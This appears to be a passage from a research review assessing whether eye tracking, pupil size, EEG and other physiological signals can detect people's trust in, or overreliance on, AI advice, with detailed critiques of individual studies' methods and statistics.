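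The share of gaze on the evidence can fall even when people check it just as much. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people checked hospital shift plans with AI advice. When the advice came with explanations, the median share of fixations on the plan itself fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. The paper interprets this as a reduced need to verify the plan by eye, but the explanations also gave people more to read. Suppose someone makes 1,000 fixations without explanations, 712 of them on the plan. If they look at the plan exactly as before but make 121 extra fixations to read the explanations, the plan's share drops to 712 ÷ 1,121, or 63.5%. A lower share is evidence of less checking only if the number of looks at the plan, or the time spent on it, also falls.

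### Pupil size and confidence

Pupils might show things that the direction of gaze can't, such as how sure a person is, which would be useful because unsure people are more open to advice. In *What the eyes, confidence, and partner's identity can tell*, Sanchez, Tomei and colleagues (2024) asked 14 people to choose which of two patches of moving dots moved closer to vertical. Participants said whether they were sure, saw a partner's answer, and then kept or changed their own. They believed that the partner was another person in some blocks of trials and a machine in others, but the researchers had programmed both partners to be equally accurate.

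Confidence was a better predictor of whether people changed their minds than the accuracy of their first answer. People were less confident when they thought the partner was a machine, and they changed their answers more often. Those extra changes were not necessarily overreliance, because both partners were right 80% to 100% of the time, depending on the difficulty, while the researchers had set the middle difficulty so that people would be right about 75% of the time.

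People's pupils widened faster before answers they later said they were sure of. The effect was small, and the lead author, Rémi Sanchez, told the psychology news site PsyPost that pupils could "slightly" predict confidence. Pupils did not predict whether people changed their minds. Although confidence was related to changes of mind, its link to pupils was evidently too weak for pupils to predict those changes.

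Sanchez and colleagues measured the pupils before participants saw the partner's answer, so the recordings could not include any reaction to the advice. Participants each completed 576 trials, resting their chins on a support, keeping their eyes on a central point and avoiding blinking while the dots moved. These conditions would be impractical in an office.

The direction of the effect is unsettled too. In the fact-checking experiment by Sun and colleagues, pupils were larger when people had no advice, which was also when they felt least confident. The other experiment linked faster widening with more confidence. Pupil size and speed of widening are different measures, and the screens without advice lacked a panel of text, which may have changed their brightness. A detector that treated wide pupils as a sign of doubt could still be wrong in either setting.

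Pupils may react to an error that a person has noticed but not mentioned. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* reports pupil and behavioural evidence of this from experiments in which researchers secretly swapped a person's choice for one they had rejected. Many participants said nothing at the time, but their later accounts suggest that they had noticed. If people react similarly to an AI's mistakes, their pupils might reveal mistakes that they doubted but accepted anyway. But these participants could compare the swapped choice with one they had just made. Someone who reads a false claim about an unfamiliar subject has nothing to compare it with, so they may have no reason to react.

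## Brain responses to machine errors and classifiers of trust

EEG can show more directly than pupil size whether someone has reacted to a machine's mistake. Seeing an error produces a characteristic EEG response within a few hundred milliseconds. Some researchers study this response by itself, expecting it to be larger when the person trusted the machine not to fail. Others use longer stretches of EEG, sometimes with skin conductance, to train a computer model to classify how much a person trusts the machine.

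### Why a trusted machine's errors might produce a larger response

When someone presses the wrong key in a fast task, the voltage over the front and centre of the scalp dips within about 100 milliseconds. Researchers call this event-related potential the error-related negativity. A rise, the error positivity, follows at around 200 milliseconds. A common interpretation is that the dip reflects automatic detection of a mismatch between expectation and outcome, while the rise reflects awareness of the mistake. Earlier research cited in *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* found a larger rise after errors that people noticed than after ones they missed.

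Similar but slightly later potentials appear when people watch someone else make a mistake. Unexpected errors tend to produce larger responses than expected ones, and a person who trusts a machine doesn't expect it to fail. Its errors should therefore produce larger responses in people who trust it more, provided they recognise the errors.

### The original experiment

De Visser, Beatty and colleagues (2018), in *Learning From the Slips of Others*, tested the idea with 21 people and got usable recordings from 19. Participants watched four computer algorithms judge which way an arrow pointed. After each arrow appeared, a circle lit up on the left or right to show the algorithm's answer. Two algorithms were right 90% of the time and two were right 60% of the time. The researchers described one algorithm at each accuracy level as the work of top programmers and the other as the work of poor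 ones.

The early dip was larger after errors than after correct answers, but did not distinguish the reliable algorithms from the unreliable ones. The later rise did. These are its average sizes in microvolts:

| | Algorithm right | Algorithm wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 90% reliable | 0.2 | 6.3 |
| 60% reliable | 1.2 | 3.6 |

An error by a 90% reliable algorithm raised the voltage about 6 microvolts more than a correct answer did, compared with about 2.4 microvolts for a 60% reliable algorithm. The stories about the programmers had no significant effect on the brain responses, and they influenced trust ratings only until participants had seen each algorithm at work.

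After each block of trials, participants rated their trust in the algorithm from 0 to 9. The rise after errors was larger when trust was higher, though the relationship was weak (standardised coefficient 0.18). De Visser and colleagues call this direct evidence that awareness of errors predicts trust in an algorithm.

The algorithms' reliability could explain the relationship between the brain response and trust, even if the two aren't directly linked. The 90% reliable algorithms made about 16 errors in each block of 160 trials, and the others made about 64. Rare events tend to produce larger positive waves in EEG, and people trust an algorithm more when it makes fewer mistakes. The statistical model relating the response to trust did not include reliability, so it couldn't separate the two explanations. A better test would compare people who watched the same algorithm but trusted it to different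 degrees.

The experiment also did not measure reliance, because participants watched the algorithms and never had to accept or reject an answer. De Visser and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

### A second test with different results

Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States ran a similar experiment with 24 employees and published it in March 2026 as *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*. They replaced the arrows with the letters S and H. Their simulated model was again right 60% or 90% of the time, but in half of the blocks it was more accurate for one letter than the other.

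| | De Visser and colleagues | *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* |
|---|---|---|
| Early dip after machine errors | Present, similar at both levels of reliability | Absent |
| Rise after machine errors | Larger for the more reliable algorithms | Present, similar at both levels of reliability |
| Later positive wave, 500 to 700 milliseconds after the answer | Not reported | Larger for errors by the more reliable model |
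| Link with stated trust | More trust went with a larger rise | More trust went with a smaller late wave, in one of four conditions |

In both experiments, rarer errors produced a larger positive response, but in different potentials. The Sandia researchers compare their late wave to a well-known response to rare events of many kinds, including ones unrelated to mistakes. A surprising but correct answer might therefore produce the late wave too. They suggest testing this, which matters for a detector because a useful assistant will sometimes surprise its user.

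The Sandia researchers also correlated brain responses with trust among people who had watched the same model, which the first experiment had not done. Of the 12 correlations (three potentials in each of four conditions), they reported one as significant. When the model was 60% reliable and favoured one letter, people with smaller late waves trusted it more (correlation −0.486).

That correlation may be due to chance. The printed p-value is 0.032, but a correlation of this size in 24 people has an uncorrected p-value of about 0.016, so the printed value is corrected for only two comparisons. Correcting for four conditions gives about 0.06, and correcting for all 12 correlations gives about 0.19.

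If the correlation is real, its direction conflicts with the original argument that people who trust the machine more should have larger responses to its errors. The Sandia researchers suggest that people who reacted less to errors lowered their opinion of the model less. Both accounts are plausible, so a large response could indicate either high or low trust. *Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation*, a review, reports that stronger activation went with lower trust in the experiment by de Visser and colleagues, but they had found the opposite.

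Researchers in the Sandia experiment occasionally asked participants whether the model's last answer had been right, and participants judged it correctly 93% to 97% of the time. This was very easy because the correct letter had been on the screen less than a second earlier.

### Detecting a single error

A warning system would have to recognise the response to a single error, not an average over many errors. Engineers have had some success with this when the error is obvious. De Visser and colleagues describe an experiment in which a person watched a robot arm reach for one of two targets. When a classifier detected an error response in the person's EEG, the arm switched to the other target mid-reach.

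The method works to some extent on people whose data was not used to train the model. *Decision-Aligned Value Learning for Selective Adoption of EEG Fusion in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) used two public sets of recordings from people who had watched machines make right and wrong choices. For people left out of training, a model using EEG alone scored about 77 out of 100 on one set and 76 on the other.

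Such a system could help when someone notices a machine's mistake but has no time to report it. It might also detect when an office worker doubts an AI's answer but accepts it anyway. To detect overreliance more generally, it would have to respond to errors the person didn't notice.

### The errors that people miss

*How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (Zhu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared brain responses to AI errors that people caught with responses to errors they missed. The researchers recorded EEG from 27 people who judged descriptions written by Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small AI model that describes images. Each participant looked at a picture for six seconds, read a sentence about it one word at a time (750 milliseconds each), and then pressed a key to say whether the sentence matched the picture. Half of the 120 sentences contained something false, such as an object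 that wasn't in the picture.

Zhu and colleagues found that false words produced larger brain responses at about 100 and 200 milliseconds when people caught the error than when they missed it. The responses to caught errors were also larger than those to words in true sentences. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the missed errors did not trigger the usual fact-checking process. They also trained models to predict from EEG whether a word or sentence was false, and the predictions were worse for the errors that people had missed.

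This study comes closest, of the EEG studies here, to measuring acceptance of wrong output. Errors that readers missed produced a weaker EEG response than errors they noticed, so a detector is least reliable in the cases it is meant to find.

Participants recognised 86% to 91% of the false sentences, depending on the kind of error, so each person missed only about seven of the 60, and an average over so few sentences is noisy. The earliest difference is hard to explain as a reaction to the word's meaning, because readers have barely begun to process a word after 100 milliseconds. It may partly reflect how attentive a person already was when the word appeared. If so, EEG might help to identify moments when people are likely to miss errors, but it couldn't show whether a sentence contained one.

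The analysis also leaves out true sentences that people wrongly rejected. Overall accuracy was 84%, which implies about 12 of these per person. If true words produced large responses when people took them to be false, the EEG reflected what the person believed, which the key press had already recorded.

### Handing attention and memory to an AI

Researchers can also measure how much mental work people leave to the machine. In *Tracking Trust in Artificial Intelligence with EEG Measures*, Feldmann-Wüstefeld and Wiese (2026) used two EEG potentials that psychologists had already linked to attention and short-term memory. Both depend on each half of the brain mainly processing what appears on the opposite side of a person's view.

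The N2pc is a brain potential that appears about a quarter of a second after a display and is stronger over the side of the head opposite the item the person is attending to. In the first experiment, people searched for a target line and reported its orientation, either alone or with an algorithm, described as AI, that suggested an answer for them to confirm or overrule. The N2pc was largest when people worked alone, smaller with an unreliable algorithm and smallest with a highly reliable one. People seem to have attended less to the target when they could depend on the algorithm, though they never ignored it completely.

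The second experiment used contralateral delay activity, a brain signal that lasts as long as a person holds items in memory and grows with the number of items. Participants had to remember the items on one side of the screen, while the algorithm was responsible for the other. The measure is the difference in activity between the two halves of the brain. If a person memorises three items on their own side and none on the algorithm's, the difference corresponds to three items. It shrinks to one if they also memorise two of the algorithm's items in case it fails.

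The difference was smaller when people worked with the algorithm than when they worked alone, and smallest when the algorithm was unreliable. Feldmann-Wüstefeld and Wiese conclude that people kept watching the algorithm's side, especially when they had reason to distrust it.

These measures could detect lapses of attention that an eye tracker can't. In the space-capsule experiments by Manzey and colleagues, some students opened every reading they needed and still didn't take in what the numbers meant. A weak N2pc might reveal that a person is looking at the evidence without attending to it. Nobody has tested this with wrong advice, and the N2pc works best when the eyes stay still and the researcher controls when and where each item appears.

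The results so far are differences between conditions. The abstract of this conference poster does not give the number of participants or the size of the effects, and it does not relate either brain potential to whether people confirmed the algorithm's wrong suggestions. As with skipped checks, paying less attention can be reasonable when the algorithm is highly reliable.

### Trust in a music recommender

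Cheung, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data*, used a task that depends on taste, whereas most of these tasks have a right answer that participants can see. They recorded EEG and pupil size from 30 people and excluded two who scored low on a questionnaire about enjoying music. Participants had rated a set of songs about three months earlier. In the experiment, they saw a recommendation system's prediction of whether they would like or dislike the next song. They then heard ten seconds of it and rated it from 1 to 9. Each person used three systems, whose predictions matched the earlier ratings 80%, 50% and 20% of the time.

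Stated trust followed accuracy from the first ten songs onwards. The predictions also changed how much people enjoyed the music. People rated songs they had liked before 0.78 points lower on average when told they would dislike them, and rated disliked songs 0.55 points higher when told they would like them.

Theta power, the strength of brain waves that repeat four to eight times a second, differed more between systems than any other EEG measure. Researchers associate theta power over the middle of the forehead with the effort of monitoring and controlling one's own actions. It was lowest for the 80% system, but it did not consistently fall as trust rose. People trusted the 20% system least, while theta power was highest for the 50% system, although the difference in theta power between these two systems was not significant.

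Cheung and colleagues suggest that theta power reflects uncertainty. The 50% system's predictions were uninformative, but people could use the 20% system by assuming the opposite of its predictions, and a learning model fitted to their ratings indicated that they did. A theta reading could therefore distinguish a system people trusted from two they trusted less, but could not rank all three.

Pupil size did not differ between the systems while people read the prediction. While the music played, it differed only for particular combinations of system, prediction and song. For example, when the 80% accurate system had predicted dislike, people's pupils were wider for songs they had liked than for songs they had disliked. When the 20% accurate system had predicted dislike, their pupils were narrower for the songs they had liked.

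The experiment recorded many cases in which a wrong prediction changed someone's rating, which is a mild form of reliance on wrong output. Cheung and colleagues did not test whether EEG or pupil size predicted how far a wrong prediction would sway someone. They pooled trials from all participants to look for differences between conditions, and they note that classifying trust trial by trial is a separate task.

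### Building a trust classifier

Akash, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *A Classification Model for Sensing Human Trust in Machines*, built one of the best-known classifiers of trust. They wanted a sensor that would let a machine respond to changes in a person's trust. Their paper describes each step in enough detail for readers to interpret the model's accuracy.

The researchers recorded EEG and skin conductance from 48 people and kept the data from 45. Participants imagined driving a car with a sensor that reported either an obstacle or a clear road. After each report, they pressed "trust" or "distrust" and then found out whether they had been correct. The sensor was always right in one block of trials and right half the time in another, and the order of these blocks varied between participants.

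**Extracting features.** The model used only the period between each report and the participant's response. The researchers divided each period into one-second epochs that overlapped by half a second, which gave about 129 epochs per person. They calculated 149 numerical features for each epoch. Of these, 147 came from the EEG, such as the strength of different brain waves and the correlation between pairs of electrodes, and two came from skin conductance.

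The researchers labelled every epoch from the reliable block "trust" and every epoch from the faulty block "distrust". They justified this with an online version of the experiment, in which 581 other people mostly pressed "trust" in the reliable block and "distrust" in the faulty one. The labels ignored which button the person wearing the electrodes had pressed, so someone who distrusted a sensor that was always right was still labelled as trusting it.

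The researchers trained a separate classifier for each person. In one version, all the classifiers used the same 12 features, chosen from the data of 33 participants. In the other, the researchers chose features for each person individually, about four on average.

They randomly divided each person's epochs into five parts, trained the classifier on four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each part had been used for testing. Average accuracy was 71.22% with the shared features and 78.55% with the individual ones.

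#### What guessing would score

Akash and colleagues don't say how often a guess would be right, but their other results allow an estimate. They report sensitivity (the share of "trust" epochs that the model labelled correctly) and specificity (the same for "distrust" epochs). If p is the share of epochs labelled "trust", then:

Accuracy = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × specificity

With individual features, sensitivity was 72.83% and specificity was 82.56%. Together with the accuracy of 78.55%, these figures imply that about 41% of cases were trust, so always predicting distrust would be correct about 59% of the time. The same calculation for the shared features gives about 55% or 56%. The classifiers were therefore roughly 15 to 20 percentage points more accurate than always predicting distrust.

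Part of that margin probably comes from how the researchers tested the models. An epoch in the middle of a trial shares half of its data with the epoch before it and half with the one after. Each of those neighbours has a four-in-five chance of being in the training data, so for about 96% of these epochs (1 − 0.2 × 0.2), the classifier was trained on part of the recording it was tested on.

The blocks cause a more serious problem because each person's "trust" epochs all came from one part of the session and their "distrust" epochs from another. The signals drift during a session, so a classifier could do well by telling early epochs from late ones. Varying the block order between participants would expose this if the researchers had trained one model on everyone, but it doesn't help when each person has their own classifier.

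The advantage of choosing features separately for each person is also doubtful. The researchers searched for the combination that gave the fewest errors on a person's epochs, then reported accuracy on the same epochs. Some of the improvement from 71% to 79% may have come from this search rather than real differences between people.

#### Testing on new people

The study came closest to testing new people with the 12 participants whose data it hadn't used to choose the shared features. Their classifiers averaged 73.13% accuracy, slightly higher than those of the other 33 participants. However, the researchers trained each of the 12 classifiers on that participant's own labelled epochs. The result suggests that the shared features are useful for other people, but doesn't show that a classifier would work on someone whose data it wasn't trained on.

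Individual results also varied widely. For the 12 people, accuracy ranged from 59% to nearly 100%.

#### Trust, reliance or accepted errors

The classifier predicts whether a person is in the reliable block or the faulty one. It doesn't predict stated trust, because nobody filled in a questionnaire, or reliance, because the labels didn't depend on participants' responses. Participants pressed "trust" or "distrust" on every trial, so the recordings could have been used to test reliance.

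A test of accepted errors would have been less informative in this experiment because participants never saw the road. They had no evidence against a wrong report and could only guess from the sensor's record. When they pressed "trust" in the faulty block, their brain and skin responses could not have distinguished a wrong report from a right one.

The model's errors would also make it a poor detector of overreliance, because it missed more than a quarter of the "trust" epochs with individual features and more than a third with shared ones. Akash and colleagues argue that mistaking trust for distrust would do little harm, because the machine would only try to increase trust. In a system meant to prevent overreliance, that response would worsen the overreliance.

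A later classifier, *PPTP* (2025), used skin conductance, heart activity and muscle activity to classify how much people trusted a robot they worked with at three levels of difficulty. Its labels came from a trust questionnaire, so it predicts stated trust. Accuracy was 77.3% with skin conductance alone, 78.5% with all the bodily signals, and 81.1% with those signals plus a measure of how well the person and robot had performed together.

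In that experiment, people reported the most trust and the highest mental load at the hardest level, and the least of both at the easiest. A model that had learned to detect mental load would therefore have appeared to detect trust.

### Following trust from moment to moment

A label of "trust" or "distrust" can't describe gradual changes, so some researchers have trained models to estimate trust on a continuous scale. In *An EEG-network-metric based approach to real-time trust inference*, ten students supervised a simulated robot arm that placed coloured blocks on a rack. The robot was either 90% or 30% accurate, and participants moved a slider whenever they felt their trust had changed. They did so between 66 and 281 times in about an hour.

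The study compared the strength of the EEG signal in each region of the head with how closely the signals from different electrodes were synchronised. It treated synchronised electrodes as a network. Network measures from the front and centre of the head predicted the slider's position better than signal strength did for all ten people, although the improvement was tiny for some. The improvement was generally smallest for those whose reported trust changed fastest.

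Each model of either kind was specific to one participant, and the researchers tested it on randomly chosen points from the same hour as its training data. Participants also used a mouse to move the slider during the recording. Brain activity over the front and centre of the head helps to control movement, so some of the apparent trust signal may have come from moving the mouse.

Qin and colleagues used a more elaborate model on data from the ten people in their satellite task. The model assumes that trust depends on an underlying state that changes gradually. A neural network first compresses 372 EEG features into two numbers, a(t). The model then treats these as a noisy view of a hidden state, x(t), and converts a cleaned-up version of them into an estimate of trust:

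x(t + 1) = A × x(t) + noise

a(t) = C × x(t) + noise

Estimated trust(t) = h(cleaned-up a(t))

Training sets the matrices A and C and the function h. Matrix A determines how the hidden state carries over from one rating to the next, so a single odd reading has less influence on the estimate.

The estimates correlated 0.600 with people's ratings on average, compared with 0.489 for a model with the same memory but no neural network, and 0.364 for one that treated each moment separately. The typical error on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.123, compared with 0.128 for the simpler model with memory (p = 0.297). The model with the neural network followed rises and falls in trust more closely, but was not clearly better at estimating the level of trust.

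For these tests, Qin and colleagues held out whole trials of about 11 minutes, which is stricter than splitting overlapping epochs at random. But for every held-out trial, the training data included other trials of the same person using the same system. Each system was also used on a separate day, as in the experiment by Rindfuss and colleagues, so the model's classifications may have been based partly on differences between days.

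The reported scores also depend on data that a live system wouldn't have, because the model estimated trust at a given moment from EEG recorded both before and after it in the trial. Qin and colleagues note that the method can run on past data alone, but they don't report how well it performs that way.

Both continuous models predict stated trust. In the satellite task, participants could also agree or disagree with the system's classifications, which were sometimes wrong. Qin and colleagues suggest combining trust ratings with these decisions in future work. Until then, the correlation of 0.6 with the ratings does not directly measure how well EEG would predict whether a participant accepts a wrong classification.

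### Reading the answer instead of the trust

In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026) approached AI mistakes by using EEG to estimate what people had seen, rather than whether they trusted the AI. They hoped that people's brains would register the right answer even when they gave the wrong one. A system that uses brain signals in this way is called a brain-computer interface.

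Seventeen people wore virtual-reality headsets that showed the view from a drone over dark terrain. When an object came into view, they had to decide whether it was a target. An AI showed its own classification by colouring a marker red or blue. The AI was fast but less accurate in some blocks, and slow but more accurate in others.

| | Fast AI | Slow AI |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before the verdict | None | 0.9 to 1.6 seconds |
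| AI's accuracy | 78% | 90% |
| People's accuracy when the AI was right | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| People's accuracy when the AI was wrong | 50.2% | 61.1% |
| EEG classifier's accuracy when the AI was wrong | 70.1% | 75.8% |

The AI's wrong verdicts did a lot of damage, especially when they appeared immediately. Baker and colleagues attribute the difference to timing, since a delay lets people form their own opinion first. The slow AI was also more accurate, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of timing. But if accuracy had been the main influence, people should have followed the slow AI more readily.

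When the AI was wrong, the classifier was right more often than the people were. It predicts whether an object is a target, not whether a person trusts the AI, relies on it or accepts its wrong output. It could still help detect accepted errors if a system raised an alarm whenever the operator agreed with the AI but the classifier's prediction differed.

To estimate roughly how useful this might be, suppose the classifier is right 70% of the time in every kind of trial, and its mistakes are unrelated to the operator's. In 1,000 trials with the fast AI, operators would accept about 679 right verdicts and up to 110 wrong ones. The alarm would catch 77 of the 110 and go off falsely 204 times. About 27% of alarms would be correct, compared with 14% if the system flagged accepted verdicts at random.

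Baker and colleagues used the classifier to improve team decisions, combining several people's responses to the same trial with and without the EEG predictions. When the fast AI was wrong, teams of eight were right 74.2% of the time using responses weighted by speed, and 81.8% with EEG added. With the slow AI, EEG raised the accuracy of four-person teams from 85.9% to 92.8%, but teams of eight were right every time without it.

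The method needs a task in which people can see the right answer. The drone operators had the object in view, however dimly, so the classifier could use their visual response to it. EEG could not recover the truth this way from someone reading an AI's false claim about an event years ago, because that person never saw the event.

The classifier's accuracy may also be overstated. For each operator, the software chose the part of the session and the reaction-time limit that best separated targets from other objects. Choosing the most favourable part of the data this way can exaggerate how well a model would do on all of it.

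The researchers simulated the teams on a computer after the experiment, using every possible combination of the 17 participants. They cite more than 11.7 million simulated decisions as grounds for statistical confidence, but those decisions came from only 17 people and about 300 trials. At the stated accuracy rates, the AI was wrong in only about 48 of those trials.

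## Mental effort and arousal as indirect signs

Sensors might also reveal overreliance without detecting a reaction to a particular error. People who leave the thinking to an assistant presumably make less effort and are less alert than people who check its answers, so a drop in effort or arousal might be a sign of overreliance. Researchers have long used EEG and heart measurements to estimate the workload of pilots and drivers.

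Using mental effort as a sign of overreliance assumes that people put in less effort when they use AI, and that they put in less when accepting its wrong answers than when accepting its right ones. Most of the studies here test only the first assumption.

### Hard decisions and wrong advice

Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*, tested whether people rely on AI differently when they find a decision hard. They recruited 45 people and excluded those who left more than ten responses incomplete, which left 34. Each participant saw 240 pictures of things such as boats and dogs, blurred by visual noise, and chose one of four labels for each. They had six seconds to answer alone, then saw the picture again with the AI's choice marked and gave a final answer. For half of the pictures, a heatmap also showed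 which parts had influenced the AI. The AI was right about 80% of the pictures at every level of difficulty.

The researchers estimated workload from two kinds of brain wave. Theta waves at the front of the head tend to get stronger as a task gets harder, while alpha waves (8 to 12 cycles per second) towards the back get weaker:

Workload = frontal theta power ÷ parietal alpha power

An algorithm sorted each person's recordings into high and low workload without using any information about the pictures. Its groups matched the researchers' labels for easy and hard pictures 79% of the time.

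Zhang and colleagues used the EEG from the first six seconds, before the AI's answer appeared, so a warning based on it could reach people before they saw the advice.

People with AI advice were more accurate than either people or the AI alone when workload was low, but less accurate than the AI alone when it was high. At high workload, the odds that they would keep their own answer when the advice was wrong were about a tenth of those at low workload (odds ratio 0.101, 95% confidence interval 0.026 to 0.210). Someone who resists wrong advice nine times out of ten at low workload would therefore resist it a little less than half the time at high workload. People's use of correct advice did not change significantly (odds ratio 0.787, interval 0.547 to 1.103).

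The heatmaps had no significant effect on reliance or accuracy. The paper reports identical statistics, to the third decimal place, for the heatmaps' effects on relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance, so one set is probably a copying error. Zhang and colleagues point out that such heatmaps often highlight a sensible area even when the AI is wrong, so they give people little help in spotting its mistakes.

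Some of the drop in self-reliance comes from the way the researchers adapted the ratio to questions with four possible answers. If a person and the AI give different wrong answers, switching to the AI's answer counts as overreliance, but keeping one's own answer doesn't count at all. Hard pictures produce more wrong first answers, which lowers the ratio even if people are no more willing to switch. Suppose the AI gives 20 wrong answers that differ from a person's first answers, and the person switches in a quarter of the cases:

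| | Easy pictures | Hard pictures |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 16 | 8 |
| First answers that were wrong | 4 | 12 |
| Right answers kept | 12 | 6 |
| Switches to the AI's wrong answer | 5 | 5 |
| Relative self-reliance | 12 ÷ 17 = 71% | 6 ÷ 11 = 55% |

The odds fall by half, from 12 to 5 to 6 to 5, although the person is exactly as willing to switch as before. This could explain a tenfold drop only if correct first answers were ten times rarer at high workload. That seems unlikely, so much of the effect is probably real.

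It's less clear that EEG is needed to find it. Participants also rated their confidence after each first answer, but Zhang and colleagues left those ratings out of the paper. They argue that asking people to rate difficulty can distract them from the task. Still, confidence predicted changes of mind in the moving-dots experiment by Sanchez and colleagues, and a model that used only confidence might have done as well as EEG did here.

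The EEG also required participants to keep as still as possible and prevented the researchers from using tasks based on text, which is what most AI assistants produce.

### One reading, two verdicts

In the picture experiment, people were most likely to follow wrong advice in decisions where their ratio of theta to alpha was high. Burelli, Calefato and colleagues, in *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception*, calculated the same kind of ratio for people writing code, but they were concerned about low values, which they took as a sign that programmers were handing the work to the AI. They suggested that coding assistants should prompt users to review the code, partly to counter overreliance.

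High workload can also be a good sign. Burelli and colleagues describe an eye-tracking experiment by Tang and colleagues in which programmers checked code written by an AI. Those who knew an AI had written the code performed better and had a higher workload, perhaps because they checked it more carefully.

| Workload reading | Reassuring explanation | Worrying explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | The person is checking the answer carefully | The person is out of their depth and will accept whatever the AI suggests |
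| Low | The task is easy for this person | The person has stopped thinking and left the task to the AI |

An alarm triggered by high workload would go off for people who carefully check the AI's output, and one triggered by low workload would go off for experts doing routine work.

Timing might help to separate these cases. Workload before the advice appears reflects how hard the question is for that person, while workload afterwards may reflect how much they check. The most worrying pattern would then be high workload that drops as soon as the AI answers. Zhang and colleagues recorded EEG in both stages but related reliance only to the first. Their data could show whether workload falls further when people accept wrong advice than when they accept right advice. If it falls equally, the drop shows only that people were glad of the help. This before-and-after comparison isn't possible when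 people put a question straight to an assistant, because there is no earlier stage.

### Essays written with ChatGPT

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025) did more than any other study to popularise the idea of disengagement. Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues recorded EEG from 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tool. They examined connectivity, which is how closely the signals from different parts of the head are related. According to a summary by Burelli and colleagues, people without tools had the strongest and most widespread connectivity, and ChatGPT users had systematically less in several frequency bands.

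ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written, according to *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool that helps people reflect on their use of AI. Kosmyna and colleagues called the reduced engagement "cognitive debt". The term implies a harm that appears later, and the evidence for that comes from a final session in which ChatGPT users wrote without ChatGPT and remained less engaged. Only 18 of the 54 participants took part in that session, according to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026).

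In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) congratulated Kosmyna and colleagues on their study but argued that the results should be interpreted more conservatively.

Even if the difference in connectivity is real, it may show only that people who use ChatGPT do less of the writing. Someone composing an essay has to find ideas, put them in order and turn them into sentences, while someone with a draft from ChatGPT mostly reads and edits. These activities would probably produce different EEG recordings even if both people were equally careful. A study could test this by adding a group who edited a draft written by another person. If their connectivity were just as low, the difference would come from editing instead of composing and would have little to do with trust in a machine.

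Two ChatGPT users might both start from a generated draft. One looks up every name and date, while the other submits the draft unread. Both have composed less than someone who wrote alone, but only the second has overrelied. To test whether connectivity differs between such users, researchers would have to plant false statements in the drafts and compare the writers who removed them with those who left them in.

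Poor recall is closer to a harmful outcome, and researchers can measure it by asking questions, without a brain recording, as Padmakumar and colleagues did in the quiz they used to validate their Offloading Score. Skill can also be tested without a brain recording. Burelli and colleagues cite a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which people who had AI help with unfamiliar coding tasks scored 17% lower on a later skill test.

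### Copilot in Word

Russell, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Neural and Cognitive Impacts of AI*, looked for signs of reduced effort when people used Copilot in Microsoft Word. Twenty people aged 18 to 25 answered reading questions from a college entrance exam, planned an event, wrote a poem, and explained why a film or album was their favourite. They did each kind of task once with Copilot and once without. They wore an fNIRS band on the forehead and a wristband that recorded heart rate, heart rate variability and skin conductance.

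| Measure | Change with Copilot |
|---|---|
| Self-reported workload | Lower for reading, planning and the poem; unchanged for the personal reflection |
| Quality of the work | Higher for reading and planning; unchanged for the other two |
| fNIRS | No significant change (p between 0.11 and 0.68) |
| Heart rate | No significant change (p = 0.074) |
| Heart rate variability | No significant change (p = 0.56) |
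| Skin conductance | No significant change (p = 0.86) |

The sensors did not detect an effect of using Copilot on the reading questions. An effect should have been easiest to find there, because Copilot could answer the questions easily and participants found the task much less demanding with its help. Russell and colleagues suggest that none of the tasks was demanding enough, even without Copilot, for a reduction in effort to show up in the fNIRS signal. If so, the method would also have trouble detecting reduced effort in much everyday office work.

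The researchers lost six people's data from each device, leaving 14 people per device. Four fNIRS recordings were too noisy, and one participant refused to wear the headband. Three wristbands had connection problems, and one participant declined to wear one. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

The fNIRS band detected more activity on the right side during the personal reflection than during reading or planning, with or without Copilot. Russell and colleagues attribute this to the use of personal memories. Only one of their four fNIRS measures differed between tasks, and it barely passed their threshold (p = 0.024 against 0.025). If the effect is real, the band was better at detecting what people were writing about than whether an AI was helping them.

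One participant described the risk of overreliance in a comment, saying they would not want to use the tool for the reading task because they would skip the effort of checking its answers and later doubt whether those answers were right. The experiment had no planted errors, so it can't show whether people who used Copilot checked its work.

### Coding with ChatGPT

Burelli and colleagues ran a larger study as a registered report, meaning reviewers accepted the plan before data collection began. The researchers finished collecting data in March 2026 and now have results. Sixty computer science students in Bari and Copenhagen each did two 20-minute programming tasks, one with ChatGPT and one without. All 60 wore EEG sensors and worked in front of an eye tracker. The 34 in Bari also wore a wristband that recorded skin conductance and heartbeats.

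When the researchers analysed both tasks together, only one of the ten measures they compared, the ratio of theta to alpha, differed significantly between work with and without ChatGPT. The ratio was lower with ChatGPT, as they had predicted. ChatGPT use, task order and the combination of the two explained about 2% of the variation in the ratio.

The ratio was also lower in the second task than in the first, by almost as much as it was lower with ChatGPT (1.03 against 1.11 on the same scale). An observer could not tell from such a drop in a programmer's EEG whether the programmer had started using ChatGPT or had been working for longer.

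When the researchers analysed each task separately, the difference in the EEG ratio appeared only in the first. In the second, people blinked more with ChatGPT. Burelli and colleagues interpret both results as signs of lower effort, since people tend to blink less when they concentrate on a screen. However, blink rate was not in the registered plan. The software also counted any loss of the eye signal lasting 200 to 400 milliseconds as a blink, which might include quick glances at the keyboard. When the researchers analysed both tasks together, ChatGPT's effect did not differ significantly between the tasks on either measure.

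Skin conductance and heart rate variability did not differ between work with ChatGPT and work without it.

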